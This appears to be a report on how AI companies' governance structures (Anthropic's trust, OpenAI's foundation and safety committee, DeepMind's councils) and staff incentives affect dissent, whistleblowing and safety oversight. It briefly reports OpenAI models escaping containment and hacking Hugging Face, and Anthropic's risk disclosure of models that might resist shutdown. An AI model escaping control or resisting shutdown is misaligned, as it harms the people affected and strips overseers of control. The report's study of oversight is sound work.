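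Four of the trust's five places were filled at the time of the October filing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trust's fields of expertise, but none of the four built their reputation in it. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was an original trustee but left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members seem well able to judge whether a director is competent and honest, but they would depend much more on other people to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

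The original design entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the outside lawyers who drafted the design. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, also required executives who decided to deploy a model under the policy's higher safeguards to send that decision to the board and the trust before going ahead, along with the internal feedback they had received. Staff objections could therefore reach the trustees while a release was still pending, but the trustees had no power to approve or refuse it.

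The trust's only publicly recorded actions are appointments. It appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board, and it has chosen new trustees such as Bernanke. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or forcing a decision on management. They may never have wanted to, or executives may have avoided decisions that the trustees would have opposed.

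### Removing a director

Who can remove a director depends on which seat the director holds. Only the trust can remove one of its own four directors. If the trustees decide such matters by majority, as they do when appointing a fellow trustee, three of the four people named above could remove one.

The founders' share of the vote decides whether the other three directors keep their seats, and the trust has no vote on those seats. To remove Dario Amodei from the board, four of the other six founders would have to vote against him, or four of the other five if his sister sided with him. Founder LLC requires more than a majority for some decisions, and this count assumes that removing a founder is not one of them. Class A holders could not remove him even if they all voted together, because they hold 49.9% of the vote and the founders hold 50.1%. Anthropic warns them in the filing that they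 generally cannot affect an election "regardless of how they vote".

### Changing the trust's powers

Before the listing, the main threat to the trust came from investors. Anthropic had written what it called failsafe provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch".

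Directors had some power to resist. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter at that stage and found that an amendment to the trust's powers needed the support of at least 75% of the board as well as of the shareholders. On a board of five, four directors had to agree. Once the trust had elected three of the five, the other two would have needed two of the trust's choices to join them to pass an amendment. According to the post, this requirement protected only what was in the charter. A separate trust agreement also governed the trustees, and changes to it might weaken them too.

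Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, and Mowshowitz thinks the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits an earlier report by The Information, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. So if the founders want to change the trust and the trustees object, the holders of Class E shares could decide whether the change passes.

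Class E is the only formal voting power that any big AI company is known to have given employees as employees. Although they cannot use it to initiate action against the founders, they can refuse to help the founders against the trust. That would give them the power to block, but only on that one subject.

This protects an internal minority more when the required majority is larger. Suppose the founders of a company with 5,000 employees, each with one vote, want to make the change. If they need the support of a simple majority of employees, 2,500 opponents can stop them. If they need two-thirds, 1,667 can. A group of 1,000 worried researchers and engineers could not block the change under either rule without persuading colleagues in sales, finance and operations that the trust was worth keeping.

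The founders also have advantages in such a vote. They employ the voters, they can choose when to hold it, and they would probably present it as a dispute between the people who built the company and outsiders. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its staff sided overwhelmingly with him. Anthropic has hired many people who care about safety, and they might behave differently. But a design that relies on employees to defend the trust works only if most of them have more confidence in the trustees than in the founders when the vote is held.

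### Replacing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. As NDTV Profit explained, it can act only through the directors it elects.

If all seven directors vote, it takes four votes to replace Amodei. The trust's four directors could do it if they all agreed. If one of them joined the other three directors in backing him, the motion would fail four to three. The trustees could then remove that director, elect another and try again. But if that director held the seat that requires additional approval, the trustees might be unable to fill it with a person of their choice. With the seat empty, the vote would tie three to three and Amodei would stay.

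The founders face the reverse problem. If four of them lose confidence in Amodei, they can install new directors in the three seats they control, but replacing him takes four of the board's seven votes, so at least one of the four directors elected by the trust must agree. If the directors in the other three seats stay loyal to him, he needs the support of only one of the trust's directors to keep his job.

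If the trust dismissed the chief executive, a majority of the founders could ask employees to help them overrule it. Trustees who expected to be overruled might decide not to act. The trust's power to replace a chief executive is therefore strongest when the founders are divided or the staff have lost faith in him. Wang and colleagues noted that the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020.

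The same calculation applies to a dispute over a release. Before the launch date, trustees who thought a model too dangerous would have to ask their directors to stop the release, and replace them if they refused. The board has a safety and risk committee whose members, Reuters reported, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. They can raise a concern with the full board, where four directors could vote to postpone a release, which is much quicker than changing the chief executive.

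### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the directors and it can remove them.

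On paper, OpenAI's foundation is a simpler and stronger check on the chief executive than Anthropic's equivalent. The foundation elects the company's whole board rather than four-sevenths of it, and Altman has no special share that would let him outvote anyone. A majority of the foundation's directors could replace the company's board, and the new board could replace Altman.

When the new structure took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, and Altman sat on both boards. A foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would mostly have been overruling decisions they had helped make. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that the nonprofit had shown little sign of imposing its own priorities on the business and was unlikely to start. The old nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

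The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and based in California. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. The most unusual is that the company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. Within a year, the foundation must also have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

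Changing the foundation's powers would therefore mean dealing with two elected officials, whereas Anthropic can alter its trust by votes within the company. That makes the foundation harder, but not impossible, to weaken quietly. One expert told Fortune in June 2026 that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the agreement if the structure got in the way of a listing at a good price. An attorney general can also be slow to act, may have other priorities, and can be voted out.

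### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has one body with explicit authority over releases, the Safety and Security Committee. It began in May 2024 as a group of directors that included Altman. He left it that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee with the power to delay a launch until its concerns were met. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

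The attorneys general strengthened the committee's position in 2025. It belongs to the foundation rather than the company. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model is within the risk limits in OpenAI's safety framework. Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors, including on safety.

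This arrangement comes closer to the hypothetical charter at the start of this report than anything at Anthropic or Google. The committee can block releases and has a right to information, and executives cannot dismiss its members. But in late 2025 it had only four members, all with other jobs, and they rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them what the tests found. Kolter's colleagues on the committee were also directors of the company whose releases they reviewed. The committee's power to block covers only releases, so the ordinary board would handle a dispute about a military contract or a commercial deal.

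No one outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee has ever used its strongest power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that he could not say whether it had stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak frankly and spare executives a public defeat. It also means that having the committee improves OpenAI's reputation whether or not the committee does anything, and that a researcher who sent the committee a warning might never learn how it responded.

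### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2021, they wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without granting it.

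DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google already owned all of the company's shares and paid for its research, and DeepMind lost large sums in most years. The founders had sold the votes that might have secured their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their unusual arrangements into their founding documents before investors took large stakes, or when investors needed a deal.

DeepMind's health business shows how insecure oversight can be when the owner can abolish it. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, and the panel published critical reports. The panel was disbanded when Google absorbed the health team in 2018.

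Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, works under Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them a majority of the votes, so they can replace the directors. All of these people can overrule Hassabis, and none of them has a duty to put safety ahead of profit, since Alphabet is an ordinary corporation.

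Google DeepMind's internal oversight consists of committees of its own managers. It described two of them in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer co-chairs, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of more advanced systems and recommends safeguards. Legg has great standing within the company, and his advice may often prevail. But Google can rewrite the principles without needing approval from anyone outside its management. In February 2025 it rewrote them to drop a promise not to build AI for weapons.

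### Protection from investors and protection from founders

The companies defend these designs mainly as protection from investors. A shareholder who wants a quick return may press for an early release, and a company that expects to handle very dangerous technology has reason to shield its leaders from that pressure. Anthropic tells investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's directors will face decisions with consequences far beyond the company, and that trustees with no financial interest in it are well placed to hold them to account.

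Much of Anthropic's structure serves that purpose. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no general vote. The public's Class A shares carry too few votes to win one. Business partners have some influence through contracts, because several of them supply computing capacity that Anthropic needs and have agreed to finance it on certain conditions. Zinner found no evidence that they had used those rights to pressure the company.

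The founders' share weakens protection from the founders themselves. It lets the seven slow down at their shareholders' expense if they favour caution, but it also protects them from shareholders who think they are being reckless if they favour speed. The holder of a 50.1% vote decides which of these happens. Mowshowitz read the filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, a position that investors did not impose.

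Anthropic's defenders can answer that the trust exists for this reason, and that it elects more directors than the founders do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, argues that a body meant to act against people with enormous financial incentives has a hard task, and that the way the trust was drafted could leave it powerless even if nobody intended this. The post was written before the listing, when Anthropic had disclosed much less. Since then the trust has gained its majority on the board, which answers part of the criticism, but the rest still applies because the founders have also gained a way to overrule the trust with employees' help.

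Giving founders some protection from the trust is also reasonable. Four trustees who know little about AI could make a bad mistake, and if the company had no way to correct them, unchecked power would only have passed from the founders to the trustees. Requiring employees to agree is a better safeguard than letting the founders act alone. An advantage of OpenAI's version is that the public officials who oversee the agreement do not work for the chief executive or own shares in the company.

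Only directors, trustees, founders or officials can use these checks. A researcher at Anthropic who believes a model is unsafe cannot call a meeting of the trust, and one at OpenAI cannot require the Safety and Security Committee to hold a vote. Both can supply evidence and hope that somebody with a vote acts on it. The Anthropic researcher's Class E shares would count only if the dispute became a contest for control of the company.

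## How do money and competition act on dissenters?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in his job within five days, although the rules that gave them this power had not changed. The directors gave way because almost the entire staff threatened to leave for a much richer company, and because investors wanted Altman back.

### Five days in November 2023

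OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur). A majority could remove any director without warning. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so Sutskever and the outsiders now formed a majority.

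In October 2025, Sutskever testified about his part in Altman's removal, in a deposition for fellow co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered it for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outsiders' request, he compiled a long memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not resolve the questions about Altman's conduct.

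Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those worked, and that two executives had complained to them of "psychological abuse". By her account, the board had the authority to overrule Altman but could not rely on him for the facts it needed to do so well.

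The directors dismissed Altman by video call at about noon on Friday 17 November. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had almost no notice. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

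On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors were already pressing for his return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. They also explored a merger with Anthropic, but Dario Amodei turned it down.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator, but the talks failed. Murati wanted to rehire Altman, and that night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

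Staff responded on Monday with a letter in which they told the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for everyone. Eventually, 745 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who apologised for his part in dismissing Altman.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of his conduct.

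The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. They also faulted the directors for acting hastily, without fully investigating or hearing Altman's side. Altman then rejoined the board.

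The lawyers' finding on safety is narrow, because directors who cannot trust what they hear about safety processes have a safety problem even if no particular product has alarmed them. But Toner was defending her own decision, and OpenAI's summary came from the board that replaced hers. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the investigators produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check either version against one.

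### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees were about to make a lot of money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was due to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value in a sale earlier that year. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they depend on such sales to turn equity into cash. The Information reported that Altman's removal put the sale at risk. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

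The sale cannot be the whole explanation. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first night, before Microsoft had offered them anything, so they seem to have acted more out of loyalty. OpenAI had also roughly doubled its staff that year, so many of the signatories probably had little vested equity to sell.

Fear that the company would collapse gave even Altman's critics a reason to sign the letter. An employee might have privately agreed with the directors but expected 600 colleagues to leave for Microsoft. If she stayed, she would own shares in a company without most of its staff. She lost nothing by signing, and her signature made a collapse less likely. Each signature strengthened this reasoning for those who had not yet signed. Toner said some staff also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

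The directors gave people with doubts little reason to resist these pressures. They offered staff one vague sentence about candour, and an executive told staff that safety was not the issue. Even Shear reportedly threatened to leave unless the directors showed him evidence for their decision. The directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had complained, but their silence made it hard for anyone at the company to defend them. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

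Taylor answered Toner's criticisms by noting that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. That figure is poor evidence of what they thought of the directors' complaints, which most of them had never seen. Nobody has published a survey of the signatories' motives, so any estimate of how much money, loyalty and fear each mattered is partly guesswork. The share sale probably does more to explain why nearly everyone signed the letter than why the revolt began. A fuller statement of reasons might have split the staff, though it might not have saved the directors once Microsoft had offered every employee a job.

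Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. At OpenAI, much of that pressure came from employees, whom people often expect to restrain a reckless chief executive.

### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI also used equity to discourage criticism from people who had left. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. These vested over several years, and employees naturally assumed that a vested unit was theirs to keep. The exit papers made that conditional:

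1. A departing employee received a release, a contract that gave up legal claims against OpenAI, and had 60 days to sign it.
2. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade criticism of the company indefinitely, and a further clause that forbade the employee to mention the agreement.
3. If the employee refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel units that had already vested.
4. Even a former employee who signed could sell units only in sales that OpenAI arranged, and the company reserved the right to shut people out of them.

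Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the refusal put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. His signature made his claim of ignorance harder to believe, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

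Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. In June it also agreed to let current and former employees take part in share sales on equal terms. Whistleblowers later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements.

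OpenAI said it never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still have worked. If people signed and stayed silent, the company had no reason to carry it out, and nobody can count the criticisms they would have made. The quick reversal is easier to explain, because current employees had just learned that the company could cancel their equity too, so its leaders had to placate far more people than a few former colleagues.

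### When money makes dissent cheaper

Money can also protect a dissenter. Researchers with rare skills can find another job quickly, and those who have already sold some shares can afford to lose their current job. Curi reported that favourable vesting schedules are among the perks that give top researchers leverage. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best people.

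OpenAI's terms partly support this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and that the company no longer required new staff to work six months before any equity vested. One purpose of the change was to let them take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares. It helps new recruits most, because someone with two years' service had already passed the six-month mark.

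Unvested equity gives employees a reason not to dissent. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years. After two years, she owns $4 million of them and would lose the other $4 million if the company dismissed her. If the share price then triples, she owns $12 million in shares and would lose another $12 million if dismissed. She can better afford to speak out, but she also has more to lose. Her decision depends partly on whether she can sell the shares she owns, because she can't use them for living expenses if she isn't allowed to sell them.

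Bargaining power is also uneven, because companies compete hardest for people who make models more capable, and those people are not necessarily the ones most worried about safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and valued rigorous debate. If his estimate was right, OpenAI kept operating after losing nearly half of these specialists, which it could not have done if its whole staff had left in November 2023.

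Incentives may influence what employees believe as well as what they are willing to say. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and "the incentives that the people are under" shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. His argument gives a reason to discount agreement among people who would all profit from being right. It does not show that their conclusion is false, and he had left his employer on bad terms.

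### What a stock market listing changes for staff

Anthropic's staff had some opportunities to sell shares before its listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described a 2025 buyback in which current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* reported that Anthropic's private share sales and buybacks came to billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's.

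Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made far larger sums available. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cited a share marketplace's estimates that about 5,100 of the company's 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million on paper, and that nearly 600 held more than $100 million. Staff could turn only part of this equity into cash immediately.

Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. Somebody with $10 million of shares could raise $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the results, if the price held. After that, most staff must use preset trading plans, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many of them must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The seven co-founders cannot sell most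 of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

Once these restrictions ease, a listing removes one source of pressure that OpenAI's exit agreements relied on. A private company can decide whether former staff ever get to sell their shares, but once the shares trade on an exchange, they can sell to anyone. An Anthropic employee with a few million dollars in the bank could then resign and criticise the company without first asking it for a chance to sell.

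The preset plans could also help dissenters by making it easier to share information inside the company. Listed companies often restrict sensitive information because employees might trade on it. Anthropic's plans are meant to reduce that risk so that executives can speak more openly to staff. If executives do, more people may learn of a worrying test result while there is still time to object. The plans also prevent an employee who sees such a result from quickly selling stock before it becomes public, so a researcher who raises the alarm may share in the loss that follows.

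Colleagues would also lose money if dissent lowered the share price. Mint's figures include about 2,800 employees who each hold more than $10 million in shares, and each would lose at least $500,000 on paper if the price fell 5%. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that Anthropic's shares first fell below their offer price in early trading on the day that Axios published employees' fears about unreleased models. AI shares had already been falling, so the timing does not show that the story caused the drop. But staff will have noticed the coincidence, and some may resent the next colleague who speaks to a reporter.

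Employees who plan to give their shares away still have a stake in the share price. Anthropic matches donations of vested shares, within limits, at three to one for people it hired before 17 May 2024 and one to one for later recruits. If an early employee pledges $2 million of shares, the company adds $6 million for charity, and the whole $8 million loses value if the share price falls. That possible loss may weigh heavily on people who joined the company to do good. But the same money could pay for independent safety research or campaigns to regulate AI companies.

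#### Speech and disclosure

American securities law limits how a company can promote its shares before regulators clear an offering. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it gave only basic facts and cited the rule that allows such notices. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* linked similar wording in October to the limits on publicity. These limits apply to the company and people who speak for it. An employee who calls a model dangerous is not really promoting the shares, but company lawyers may still urge everyone to say as little as possible.

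At Anthropic, the restrictions did not stop staff from speaking. In September 2026, between the confidential and public filings, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times described several other researchers who spoke out that week.

Going public also obliges a company to tell investors about serious risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that these filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist shutdown. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. The company also listed the possible loss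 of key staff as a risk, which officially acknowledges their bargaining power.

Such warnings give dissenters something to cite, but they also protect the company, because investors will find it harder to sue over a danger that Anthropic described in advance. The protection weakens if a company describes a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Facebook over the misuse of users' data. An employee's memo showing that a safeguard had already failed could therefore be important to the company's lawyers. But the duty is to tell investors about threats to their investment, so a company can fully disclose a danger and still release the model.

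Anthropic's share classes prevent public investors from outvoting its founders, but investors can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. David Hsu, a Wharton business school professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

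OpenAI's staff may wait longer to sell on an exchange. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially in June but said a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In September it was seeking $30 billion from private investors and had delayed the listing, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, it keeps much of its control over when employees can sell their equity.

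### The case against slowing down alone

Many leaders of AI companies accept much of what their dissenters say about danger, but reply that a company that slows down alone will lose customers, researchers and investors to rivals that carry on. They argue that the world would then face nearly the same risk, with a less careful company in the lead. The Irish Times reported that Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. That Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

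Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as giving investors the same message, apart from a promise to admit outside evaluators. He also noted the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. The Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported Anthropic's warning that competitive pressure, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission.

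Even a researcher who proves that a model is dangerous may lose this argument, because the leaders' case depends on what other companies will do. Leaders know more about rivals' plans than most of their staff do, and nobody can test a prediction about the effects of a pause if the pause never happens.

The argument from competition is stronger against some proposals than others. A company that permanently stopped training new models would leave the field to others, including the Chinese start-ups that now make competitive models. A six-week delay would weaken its position much less. Some dangers come from a company's own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI could have prevented that attack by halting the test, whatever its competitors were doing. The training delay that Anthropic reported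 also suggests that competition does not rule out every costly pause.

Competition also limits what dissenters can achieve by leaving. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built one of its strongest competitors. Their departure may have put more safety-minded people in charge of a leading company, but it also gave OpenAI another rival, and competition between the two now adds to the pressure on both not to slow down.

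Antitrust law gives leaders another reason to avoid a joint pause. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared legal trouble under it if they agreed to one. The fear has some basis, because American law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as a serious offence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The court held that believing competition is dangerous does not excuse an agreement to suppress it.

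But under the ban on such agreements, a company can still delay a release on its own, or ask Congress for rules that would slow all companies or for permission to coordinate. A dissenter can therefore accept the antitrust objection to a private pact and still ask leaders to take either step. Neither Amodei's essay nor his rivals' support for it committed any company to go first, and Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after he published it.

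## What happens to a concern raised through a company's own channel?

Company leaders have good reason to let staff bypass their managers when raising a concern, because a manager may have made the mistake being reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for doing this.

A company is three weeks from releasing a model. Its testers have checked whether the model could help a well-funded group design a new biological weapon, and have recorded a pass because it stayed below the danger threshold. A researcher on another team notices that the version they tested refused many of the questions. She repeats the test on a version trained not to refuse, and it crosses the threshold. The head of testing thanks her but doesn't change the recorded pass.

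### The concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is open to anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. It protects former employees only where European law requires it.

The researcher first has to decide what kind of report to make. She knows that the test was wrong but not why, so she may not know enough to choose. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its testing rules as misconduct. It treats an honest mistake or a lenient judgement as an "AI Safety Concern", a category that also includes noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework.

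An OpenAI employee who alleges misconduct can go to her manager, human resources, legal or security staff, the Compliance team, or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises to update the employee within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may also tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. In some cases, it contacts the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation.

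OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussion first, as she has done. She can then take hers to Compliance, by name or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults people who know the subject to establish whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. If they do, Compliance can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and close it. Otherwise it may refer the concern to senior executives, to the Safety Advisory Group (which advises OpenAI's leaders on risk) or to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

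OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Compliance will tell the researcher when the review is finished and will share the outcome "to the extent appropriate". The policy gives her no appeal and no direct route to the committee.

The procedure would help her if senior leaders did not know about the second test. It would help much less if they had read both results and preferred the first, because they would already have the information. Neither route requires OpenAI to delay the release while someone investigates her report. Even if she alleged misconduct and OpenAI met its deadline, the 30-day update could arrive nine days after the launch.

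OpenAI has some reason to treat safety concerns less formally. Researchers often disagree honestly about what a test shows, and formally investigating every dispute would put people under suspicion for their technical opinions. Compliance officers also can't judge a biology test without expert help. But those experts may be the people whose judgement the person raising the concern is questioning, and the procedure for safety concerns doesn't guarantee an independent expert.

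Reporting anonymously would only partly protect her. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, and Compliance can exchange messages with her without learning her name. But if only four people knew about the second test, describing it would narrow the possible reporters to those four. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the line anonymously. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI promises to respect anonymity but does not repeat that explicit ban.

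She also needs to be careful how she gathers evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include mishandling restricted data and taking documents outside the company's computer systems when the law doesn't protect doing so.

### The same concern at Anthropic

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, examined it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published.

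Employees and directors can use the procedure, and AIWI thought that research partners probably could too. They can report anonymously through an outside service. When AIWI wrote, reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was the executive in charge of the framework. Any report about his behaviour went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, now sets minimum standards for this channel. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Amodei sits on the board, so sending such reports to her would satisfy the rule, even though she and Kaplan co-founded the company.

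Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic rejected, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. These duties are firmer than OpenAI's duties in handling a safety concern, but the framework does not set a deadline in days or require anyone to tell the reporter the result.

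The researcher's main difficulty is that she needs to point to a breach. The July version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results and the reasoning behind its decisions, but it does not require a model to pass any particular test before release. Anthropic says these reports should be candid and that it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. She could argue that a report based on the faulty test fell short of those standards.

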